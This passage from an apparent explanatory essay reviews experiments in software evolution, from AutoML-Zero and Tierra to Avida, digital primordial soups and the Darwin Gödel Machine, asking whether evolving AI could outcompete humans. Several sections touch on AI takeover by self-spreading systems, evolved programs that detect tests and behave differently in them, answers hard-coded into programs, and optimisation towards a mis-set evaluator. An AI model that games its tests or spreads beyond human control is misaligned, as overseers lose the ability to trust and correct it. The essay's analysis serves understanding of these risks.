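Each candidate is a program with three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes predictions and one learns from the correct answers. In the main experiments, all three parts start empty. The system then repeats four steps:

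1. Remove the oldest program from the population.
2. Pick a few programs at random, usually ten, and find the one that makes the best predictions.
3. Copy it.
4. Usually mutate the copy, by adding or removing an instruction, changing part of one, or replacing all the instructions in one of the three parts with random ones.

The operations are ones students typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplication and sines. They do not include derivatives, which neural networks normally need in order to learn.

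The programs had to tell apart two kinds of small pictures, such as cats and trucks. In 13 of 20 experiments, evolution produced an algorithm that beat a simple neural network designed by people. The best one answered 84.1% correctly on the final test, compared with 82.2% for the neural network. It calculated its own gradients, which show how to adjust the weights to reduce errors, and used several other techniques that researchers had already invented.

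Real and colleagues ran these experiments on 10,000 processor cores for five days. They say that their system could test 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms per second on each core. At those speeds, one experiment would try

10,000 × 432,000 seconds × 2,000 to 10,000 ≈ 9 trillion to 43 trillion candidates.

The real number may be lower, because harder tasks take longer to run. Either way, evolving a short program took an enormous number of attempts. Random search would have needed many more. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only one random program in ten million was acceptable, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. Its advantage grew on harder tasks. When the data came from a small neural network, random search found no solution, while evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks.

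People gave the system more help with backpropagation than the paper's title, *Evolving Machine Learning Algorithms From Scratch*, suggests. For that experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a network trained by backpropagation needs, and they fixed the length of each part of the program. In the main experiments they allowed many more operations but still chose the three-part structure and the tasks. AutoML-Zero comes close to the evolved, non-trivial software that Yampolskiy could not find in 2018, but it had some human help.

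Holloway told Mind Matters that evolved programs "tend to optimize for quick hacks instead of fundamental insights", which is partly true. When Real and colleagues used only one task, evolution produced a program with the answer written into it. Programs that could learn evolved only when the researchers used many tasks. Some of these programs also set their learning speed using an unrelated quantity that happened to have the right value, and they failed on larger images until the researchers corrected them by hand. But evolution also produced backpropagation, which is a general method. Whether it found a general method or a shortcut depended on whether the test rewarded generality.

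AutoML-Zero also weakens the argument that no series of useful intermediate steps leads to a new function. Real and colleagues found a series of smaller inventions leading to the final algorithm, each of which improved its predictions. We can't assume that every useful program can be reached this way. Their language had no loops, for example, so evolution would have to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

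### Limits of random mutation

The successes mostly involve small edits to existing code, or short programs written in a language designed for the purpose. Langdon writes that genetic programming, which tries to build whole programs from small sets of instructions, could not evolve even the sort of program expected of a first-year undergraduate. Genetic improvement avoids this problem by making a few tiny changes to software people have already written. Because it reuses existing code by copying and swapping statements, it will rarely supply a missing piece that appears nowhere in the program.

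Selection also needs some mutants to be a little better or worse than others. In the sorting experiments, most mutants either worked perfectly or failed completely, with relatively few in between. A population can survive under those conditions, but selection gives it little direction.

Large programs add another difficulty, which Langdon, in *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, measured in an image-processing program. More than 53% of the mutants compiled and produced exactly the same output as the original. Changes deep inside the program were especially unlikely to matter. When a change was more than 30 nested function calls down, it almost never affected the output, even if it altered the values that the program was calculating there. (This leaves out cases where the program itself detected an error.)

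Errors caused by random changes can disappear before they reach a program's output because programs throw away information as they run. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, 3 and 90. If a mutation turns the 3 into a 7, the function still returns 90, so the code that calls it is unaffected. With 30 nested layers of such functions, most errors disappear before they reach the output.

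Deep code is therefore very robust, but this robustness does not help it improve. If a change has no effect on the output, testing the output cannot show whether the change was good or bad. Langdon concludes that automatic methods that rely on testing will have difficulty with deeply nested code. One could test the inner functions separately, but someone would then have to decide what each should do.

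Petke and colleagues think further progress will require edits that are more like human programmers' edits and target particular faults. Many researchers now use language models to suggest such edits. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) explains that traditional genetic improvement mostly manipulates a program's syntax, while language models can take account of what the code means. GI-Agent, one of the systems at the 2026 workshop, also records which edits failed and uses those records to choose the next ones, so its mutations are no longer random.

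## Whether evolution in software keeps producing new things

In all of those experiments, an outside program did the copying, and people decided what counted as an improvement. Digital organisms copy themselves, so they can keep evolving without anyone setting a goal. The argument that evolving AI could displace humans holds only if that evolution advances a long way before it levels off.

### Tierra

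In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) set out to create programs that would evolve structures he had not designed or foreseen. He thought real machine code was too brittle for this, though the later tests on executable files suggest that he was too pessimistic. He also worried that evolving machine code might become a virus that kept changing and was hard to eradicate. The programs in his system, Tierra, therefore run only on a virtual computer and are harmless outside it.

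Ray gave Tierra's language two unusual features. First, it has only 32 instructions, and none of them includes a number. In most machine languages an instruction includes a number, such as a memory address, so each combination is effectively a different instruction. Redcode, the language of a programming game called Core War, appears to have ten instructions but by Ray's count has about 10¹¹. Second, Tierra's programs use complementary patterns to locate other parts of the code. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest 1110.

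Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, in a memory that held 60,000. This ancestor found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted to get its length. It then reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and released the copy as an independent program. The virtual computer flipped one bit in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contained a copying error. Once memory was 80% full, a "reaper" deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though it deleted programs that caused errors sooner.

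Tierra's most famous result, the appearance of programs that Ray called parasites, can come from a single flipped bit. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying routine. If the third digit flips, it becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its own length as 45 instructions, and its offspring lack the copying routine. They cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, so they can run their neighbours' copying routines. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

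An arms race followed. Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around the immunity. Hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and evolved into forms that could reproduce only in groups. Cheats then invaded these groups.

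The arms race supports Müller and colleagues' claim that exploitation can evolve without intelligence. However, the ordinary parasites harmed their hosts only indirectly, by competing with them for memory and processor time.

All this came from a program that could only copy itself, but the variety did not keep growing. Standish reports in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that Tierra failed the philosopher Mark Bedau's test of unbounded evolution. The fossil record since the Cambrian period passes it.

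### Avida and the EQU function

Tierra's programs reproduced and exploited each other, but got no reward for doing anything else. Avida also rewards its organisms for performing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether random mutation and selection could produce a function that needs many instructions working together.

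The researchers chose a function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has 26 instructions, and only one, nand, performs logic. EQU takes at least five nand operations, coordinated with instructions that move the data around. The shortest program they could write for it had 19 instructions.

The ancestor had 50 instructions and could copy itself but couldn't perform any logic functions. Its descendants could perform nine such functions to earn extra energy, which let them run faster. The two easiest functions each doubled an organism's energy, and EQU, the hardest, multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine got about 34 million (2²⁵) times as much energy.

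EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues traced one of these step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the winning line of descent and depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions. Replacing any one of the 35 destroyed EQU, yet a single mutation had produced it. This was possible because simpler functions already used 22 of the 35.

Of the 111 steps on the way to EQU, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The mutation just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that version of the genome, but when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

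The researchers then ran 360 more populations in which they stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, and 124 of them (34%) still evolved EQU. Chance could explain the difference from the original 46%. But when the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it.

### Whether Avida's designers built in the answer

Mind Matters attributes Avida's successes to its designers, which is partly right. Lenski and colleagues rewarded functions that turned out to be good steps towards EQU, and EQU did not evolve in populations without those rewards. They also included nand in the language and made the rewards enormous. Even a doubling of energy is a far larger advantage than the 10% in the earlier calculation of how fast a variant spreads.

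However, the experiment rebuts the claim that random mutation cannot produce a function with many interdependent parts. The designers put no code for EQU in the ancestor and did not fix the route to it. Unlike Holloway's word ladders, Avida offered many paths. The populations took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, and none of the eight simpler functions was present in every organism that gave rise to EQU.

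Avida is therefore good evidence that selection can produce complex abilities when the intermediate steps are rewarded, but it doesn't show how many environments reward them. Customers pay for software that does part of a job, so the market probably rewards many intermediate steps towards more capable AI. Intermediate steps towards surviving without humans may be much less useful. For example, an agent that can rent a server but can't pay for it will soon lose the server and stop running.

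The list of rewards also limited what the experiment could produce. The winning line of descent performed all nine functions by its 306th change. After that, it had no new function to gain, though it could still become more efficient.

### Self-copying without a designed ancestor

Ray and Lenski's team each began with a program that could already copy itself, so a critic could say that a person had designed the most important part. Other researchers have started without such a program. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that the computer scientist John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied whether self-replicating programs could arise without a designed ancestor in several programming languages.

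Their main experiment used a minimal language with ten instructions, two of which copy a single byte. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The computer then repeatedly paired programs at random, joined each pair into a 128-byte string, ran it and split the result in two. Since a running program can overwrite any part of the string, it can copy itself over its partner. Nothing scored the programs or rewarded them for copying.

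In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers happened about as often without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, and that random mutations and lucky starting strings play a small part.

In a July 2026 paper, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, largely withdrew that conclusion. The 2024 experiment could detect a self-copier only after it had spread, so they tested individual programs in *BFF* for the ability to copy themselves. The soup went through about 5 million programs before producing its first self-copier. Completely random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Also making it easier for a program to find the start of its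 partner reduced the figure to 94,000. At that rate, a soup as large as the one in 2024 would usually contain a self-copier before any program ran. Interaction between programs lets a self-copier spread, but it is not an especially good way to find one.

Whether self-copying programs emerge depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto a neighbouring program, and self-copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, and the shortest self-copier the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 25 bytes. Neither version produced a self-copier in billions of program runs, although hand-written ones spread quickly. The critics are right that this kind of evolution is very unlikely to start in some languages.

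These experiments resolve the objection about the ancestor, but they add little support to the displacement argument, because that argument starts with AI systems people have already built.

### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

Self-copying programs are of little interest if they only copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) set them a second task, calculating polynomials. They used the instruction set of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, and started with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes. They divided the programs among 32 separate grids, or niches, and assigned each niche a polynomial such as 2n, n² + n or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program needs loops to calculate the harder polynomials.

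Before a program could interact with a partner, the computer tested it on three values of n. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting, while one that passed had a chance of up to 100%, reduced if it ran slowly. Even a program that passed had to copy itself over its partner to reproduce. The partner usually came from the same niche, but 5% of the time it came from anywhere in the population.

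The first successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved polynomials fell. A second type then took over, which used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory. Copying this way took only about four bytes and left the rest free for calculation. When the researchers disabled that instruction, a slower kind of compact copier evolved. In these experiments, the method of reproduction itself evolved, which is impossible in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

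For comparison, Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the computer did the copying. After a million rounds, the share of runs that solved each kind of polynomial was:

| Polynomials | Programs copy themselves | Computer copies them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | Large majority | Large majority |
| 10 quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Having to reproduce made the programs worse at everything else, because the copying code took up space and the copies contained errors. An engineer who only wanted the polynomials would not let the programs copy themselves.

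The niches were essential. When the researchers gave the whole population a single polynomial at a time, it solved at most 15 of the easiest ones, even though 32 times as many programs were working on each. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers did not help, presumably because a program whose answer is nearly right may need completely different code to get it exactly right. With separate niches and a little mixing between them, programs that had solved an easy polynomial could move into a niche with a harder one and adapt. This agrees with the Avida result, in which hard functions evolved when easier ones were also rewarded.

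Some programs also evolved to behave differently during the test. The computer stored the value of n in one register, a small storage slot in the processor, and set that register to zero when two programs interacted. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check the register and, if it was not zero, to stop early or skip the copying step, which reduced their penalty for running slowly. Selection can therefore produce different behaviour in tests and in use, even in 32-byte programs with no intention to deceive, if the two situations differ in a detectable way and behaving differently gives an advantage.

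### What counts as open-ended evolution

Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended because it produced forms he had not designed. Bedau, working with Norman Packard and Emile Snyder, wanted a stricter test that would separate adaptation from luck. As Standish explains it, researchers run a second copy of the model, called a neutral shadow, with selection switched off. A species that does no better than its counterpart in the shadow model is probably just drifting. They then track three numbers:

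- Diversity is the number of species.
- Mean cumulative activity adds up each species' population over its lifetime, leaves out the part that the shadow model accounts for, and averages the result over all species.
- New activity is the number of species that newly cross a threshold above which luck is an unlikely explanation, divided by diversity.

Evolution passes the test if diversity grows without limit while both kinds of activity stay positive. A system with limited diversity fails even if it keeps producing new adaptations, in which case Bedau calls it "bounded, creative".

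The fossil record passes the test, but part of its growth in diversity may have come from geography. Standish points out that when a supercontinent breaks up, each piece evolves its own species. If the number of species on a continent grows in proportion to its area to the power 0.3, splitting one continent into six equal ones multiplies the total number of species by 6⁰·⁷, or about 3.5.

Simple activity counts keep rising as long as a species survives, even if nothing changes. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated world, therefore adds a second measure that counts a component only while its share of the population is growing.

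Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term for any system that produces a sequence of things, whether or not it evolves. Their definition depends on an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing everything up to time t, and let E stand for the average. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

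- Novelty: for every t and every T after it, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something less predictable is still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given item easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns all there is to learn about it. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of static, each change is surprising, but it fails the learnability condition because seeing the earlier kinds does not help the observer predict the next.

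The two approaches can give different results. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. It would not pass Bedau's test because it had no growing collection of species. Conversely, a simulation that kept producing well-adapted species with only minor differences could pass Bedau's test but would soon become predictable.

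Taken literally, both definitions require evolution to continue forever, which nobody can observe. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

### Why evolution in computers levels off

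Selection for shortness is one likely cause in Tierra. If all programs get equal processor time, shorter ones can copy themselves faster, so extra code is a burden unless it is immediately useful. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that Tierra's smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the 80-instruction ancestor. Ray knew about this bias and included a setting that gave longer programs more time. Avida also gives organisms energy in proportion to their length, and the first organisms to perform EQU had as many as 356 instructions.

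Simple environments are another cause. Avida's organisms ran out of functions to learn, and Hughes and colleagues blame AdA's plateau partly on the limited richness of its tasks. They also cite four conditions that the researchers Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley consider necessary for open-ended evolution:

1. Individuals must meet some minimum standard before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard.
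3. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

Lenski's experiment did not meet the second condition, because performing EQU did not create a tenth function for programs to perform. Tierra did better on this condition, since each parasite was an opportunity for a hyper-parasite. The Z80 experiment clearly did not meet the fourth condition, because it limited programs to 32 bytes.

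Limited memory restricts populations as well as individual programs. Tierra's memory held only about 375 programs of the original size, far fewer than the bacteria in a drop of pond water. But memory was not always the tightest limit. When Cicala and colleagues increased the number of niches from 32 to 64, giving the programs a richer set of tasks, programs evolved that could calculate sixth-degree polynomials, still in 32 bytes.

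Standish found a different obstacle in Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology. The model could support twice as many species only if the share of pairs of species that affected each other fell by about half. But new species inherited their parents' connections to other species and gained about as many as they lost, so the share stayed the same and diversity stopped growing. Programs that all compete for the same memory might have a similar problem.

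Fixed rules may also limit what software can evolve. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programs in *Computational Life* depend on an interpreter that never changes. They can evolve new uses for its instructions but cannot add new ones. This limit is probably less serious than it sounds, because people have written all kinds of software for processors with fixed instruction sets.

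Finally, selection can remove the variation that evolution needs. Hintze explains that selection tends to lower the mutation rate because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In software, unlike in living things, the rate can fall to zero, and the software then stops evolving.

Researchers have tested some of these explanations one at a time, as Cicala and colleagues did with niches. Nobody yet knows how much each contributes, and removing one limit may only reveal another.

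### Open-endedness and undecidability

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, asked whether there is a mathematical limit as well. They first define evolution as open-ended if, for every time, there is a later time at which the system is more complex. This definition is too easy to satisfy. If complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces something, a computer that just counts 1, 2, 3 and so on meets the definition, because there is always a larger number that takes a longer program to produce.

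They therefore define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps exceeding its previous maximum and never falls very far. They also use measures that treat random strings as simple. One of these, sophistication, splits the shortest description of an object into a structured part and a random part, and measures only the structured part.

In rough outline, they argue that everything the system does follows from its rules, its starting state, its environment and the time, so a complicated state can be described briefly by saying when it occurs. Suppose an algorithm could compute the time at which the system becomes adapted to its environment for the i-th time. Each such time could then be described by that algorithm and the number i. The algorithm's length is fixed, and infinitely many values of i are essentially random and so add almost no sophistication. Complexity would therefore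 keep falling back to a low level, and the evolution would not be strongly open-ended.

Strong open-ended evolution is therefore possible only if predicting adaptation is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. The best-known undecidable problem is working out whether any given program will ever stop.

This does not explain why Tierra levelled off. Ray says that instruction sets like Tierra's can perform any computation, which is the usual source of undecidability, so Tierra probably had undecidability and stalled anyway. The proof also assumes infinitely many possible states, whereas Tierra's 300,000 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰³⁰⁹, possible contents. No experiment will ever exhaust that many, and practical causes make evolution stall long before then.

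The result implies that if evolving software were strongly open-ended, no single algorithm could predict all its adaptations. That would make the software harder to supervise, but people could still limit its memory or switch it off.

### What experiments had shown by 2026

By 2026, researchers had shown that self-copying programs can arise from random bytes, evolve better ways to reproduce and acquire functions that depend on dozens of instructions. These functions were still very simple, such as comparing two strings or calculating a cubic polynomial. Random mutation did not build anything like a modern application in these experiments, let alone an AI system.

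Critics can say that evolution in software has repeatedly stalled, even with generous rewards and tolerant languages. People who fear evolving AI can reply that many of the limits came from small artificial worlds, and that software on the internet would have far more room and tasks. The experiment with 64 niches partly supports this reply, but the advance from cubic to sixth-degree polynomials is much smaller than what surviving on the internet would require.

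Also, the displacement argument only requires evolution to continue until AI systems can outcompete humans. AlphaGo's improvement must have a limit, since Go has a finite number of positions, but it became better than every human player before reaching that limit.

Hughes and colleagues think large AI models could remove one of the old obstacles. A model trained on human writing can partly predict what people find interesting, so it can help select which results to keep as well as suggest changes. They said in 2024 that such models were not yet open-ended by themselves, partly because developers trained them on fixed datasets. Some newer systems keep an archive of AI agents that rewrite their own code, so a weak early version can still become the ancestor of a better one, much as the solver of an easy polynomial did in the Z80 experiment.

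## What changes when AI proposes the changes instead of chance

Most of the evidence so far on how rarely changes help comes from programs that change at random. This hardly ever happens outside experiments, because computers correct most copying errors and a person or a program writes nearly all new code. The online post that defended evolution against the charge of being slow and clumsy argues from this that changes to code need not be small or random. Software that can learn changes itself in ways that are far from random, and selection can then act on the results.

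According to this reply, random mutation is inefficient, but that doesn't matter. Whether the reply is right depends on how often the proposed changes help. In the earlier example, a model that takes three days to copy itself needed about 8,000 years to find an improvement that turns up once in a million random changes. If an AI system proposed the changes and one in ten helped, the model would need about a month.

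### Chaitin's evolving software

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, tried to prove that random mutation and selection can improve software, and to work out how fast. In his model, an organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is a program that turns one organism into another. A mutation program of n bits has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so short ones are more likely than long ones. If the mutant outputs a larger number than its parent, it replaces the parent.

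Chaitin then asked how many mutations it takes to reach the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output. Martin-Delgado (2011), in *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution*, summarises the answers for three methods. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Method | Mutations tried | If N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | 2ᴺ | About 10³⁰ |
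| Random mutation with selection | Between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Design | N | 100 |

Random mutation with selection is slower than design, but much closer in speed to design than to exhaustive search, because selection keeps earlier progress.

The proof relies on a particular constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Anyone who knew its first N binary digits could calculate a number about as large as the target. So the organism contains an estimate of the constant, and one family of mutations raises the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a mutation raises it too far, the new program never stops, and selection rejects it. A designer who applies these mutations in order fixes one more digit with each, which takes N steps. Chance has to wait for the right one to come up. The mutation for the k-th digit comes up about once in k tries (ignoring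 constants and logarithms), so the total wait is roughly

1 + 2 + 3 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 ≈ N²/2.

The model is a long way from real software. No program can decide in every case whether another program will stop, so Chaitin assumes an oracle that can. He uses it to compare organisms and to skip mutations that would never finish, though he calls the second use questionable. The model has only one organism at a time, and it counts the mutations tried but not how long each takes to run. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) describes a later version by Abrahão in which programs have limited running time. This version still needs only about N²(log N)² mutations, so the speed does not depend entirely on unlimited computing.

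The mutations are a bigger problem for using this result against the random-mutation objection. They run the organism, measure its fitness and write a new program with a better estimate, which is more like a programmer's work than a typing error. In earlier papers, Chaitin used mutations that changed only a few bits, and he could show only that evolution would succeed in exponential time, a result Yampolskiy quotes in his review. Chaitin's work therefore doesn't support the idea that typing errors would improve software. It does suggest that random selection can work well among the right kinds of changes.

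Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, built a version that a computer can run. Their organisms are grids of ones and zeros that evolve towards a target grid, and mutations that produce a more regular grid are more likely. This bias sped up evolution, though they expected the advantage to shrink for less regular targets. They did not count the time needed to calculate the probabilities, which is the step that takes the most computation.

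*Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (Cepelewicz, 2018) reports that most experts doubt whether life works this way, since nobody knows of a natural mechanism that would bias mutations like this. For software, a language model may be such a mechanism. It has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so it proposes meaningful changes far more often than gibberish.

### Lo and Zhao on the speed of adaptation

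*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares evolution with and without directed variation more directly. In this draft of 20 November 2026, the economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao imagine a population whose members each choose one of two actions. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and only those who chose the matching action have offspring. If the first state occurs with probability p, the population grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose the action that matches it. If they all chose the same action, they would die out the first time it didn't match the environment.

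Suppose a fraction f choose the first action instead. The growth they lose per generation, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, growth regret is about 0.081, so a population with the right behaviour would grow about 8% faster per generation.

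Lo and Zhao then suppose that p suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour for the new environment. They compare three ways in which the population might adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, and the population adapts only because the few well-adapted individuals leave more descendants. Growth regret eventually shrinks at a rate of 2Δ, where Δ is the initial regret of the others, 0.081.
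- In Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn. They close a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation and pass the improvement on. The rate is −2 log(1 − λ).
- In agent-directed evolution, they first generate several variants of themselves. An evaluator picks the best, which then learns as before. The rate is the Lamarckian one plus an amount that depends on how good the best variant is likely to be.

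Their ranking theorem says that agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, provided that

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

In this example, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. Learning makes individuals more alike, which weakens selection, and slower learning does not make up for that loss.

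In Lo and Zhao's simulations with λ at 10%, Darwinian evolution took an average of 145 generations to cut growth regret to 1% of its initial value, and Lamarckian evolution took 22. (The earlier example of a 10% advantage also took 145 generations, but that is a coincidence.) Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. Darwinian evolution also slows down much more if the right behaviour is rare at first. By Lo and Zhao's formula, making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, and if nobody has it, the population never adapts.

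Extra variants bring diminishing returns. In the example, each variant can close at most half of the remaining gap, so even an unlimited number would only about double the rate achieved with one. But an agent that optimizes only for speed has no reason to stop adding them. Lo and Zhao illustrate this with a system of roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the agents had found a proof, in about 88 hours, that solutions can break down even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The agents then spent 17 hours writing out the proof and checking it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

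The comparison only partly supports the reply to the random-mutation objection. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant an agent proposes moves towards the optimum, which a critic would want to see demonstrated. Their Darwinian population has no mutations at all, so the 145 generations leave out the wait for a useful mutation. Lo and Zhao also count generations rather than time, and a generation in which an AI system writes and tests ten variants may take far longer than one in which a bacterium divides.

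### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's other main result is that agents approach a wrong target just as quickly as they would the right one. Suppose the evaluator rewards variants for getting close to 0.5, when the best value is 0.6. The agents' scores keep improving, but their true growth regret stalls at about 0.020, a quarter of what they started with, and generating more variants only gets them to 0.5 sooner.

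Natural selection eventually corrects the population because it depends on how many offspring individuals actually have, not on the evaluator's scores. The few individuals that behaved correctly all along take over, but in the example this happens at only about a quarter of the rate of ordinary Darwinian evolution. A smaller error would take even longer to correct.

This kind of correction does not weaken the displacement argument. In the model, the right behaviour is whichever leaves the most descendants. If AI systems spread without human choice, selection would correct them towards whatever spreads best, which might not be what their developers wanted.

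### Language models as a source of mutations

For several years, engineers have used language models to write the variants in evolutionary algorithms. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Evolution through Large Models, a system that used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve made the method well known. Both systems keep a collection of programs, show some of the best to a language model, ask it for a better one, then run and score the result. Good programs join the collection and serve as examples for the next attempt.

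However, a better solution to a mathematical problem does not normally make either system better at finding the next one, because self-improvement requires the system to work on itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that give a language model tools and instructions for working on code. Since each agent is itself code, it can work on itself.

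The system starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but those that already have many working offspring are less likely to. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. Have the parent examine the records of its own attempts at the tests and propose a new feature.
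3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, test it on more.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source software. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

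Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. Early agents could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could work on particular lines. Others made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The table gives the best scores, using a smaller set of Polyglot tasks than the figures above:

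| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so it always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference because it let the system go back to an older agent, or keep a weak one that later turned out to be useful. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. This resembles the evolution of EQU in Avida, which sometimes depended on a harmful mutation.

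Most of the system's gain did not require its agents to become better at improving themselves. In a version where the first agent wrote all the changes, the score still rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full system. However, progress in the first-agent version tapered off quickly, so the gap might have grown in a longer run.

### How often the AI's changes worked

Even when a language model wrote the changes, they often broke the program. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, and 32.5% could in the versions without an archive or without self-improvement. Schulte and colleagues found that 36.8% of random changes to ordinary software were neutral. The comparison is loose because adding a feature is a much bigger change than swapping two statements, but it shows that directed changes can be useful even if many of them break the program.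 The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with 80 attempts, while AutoML-Zero needed trillions to build a short program from basic operations.

The number of attempts matters because testing is slow. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or around four hours per new agent. A computer can generate thousands of random mutants in that time, but it still has to test them. If each test takes hours, a method that is right one time in a million is impractical. Directed variation therefore helps most when testing is slow.

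Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model that wrote the changes, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026. The system AIDE², which used a newer model, gives a more recent estimate of how often changes help.

### AIDE² and whether improvement speeds up

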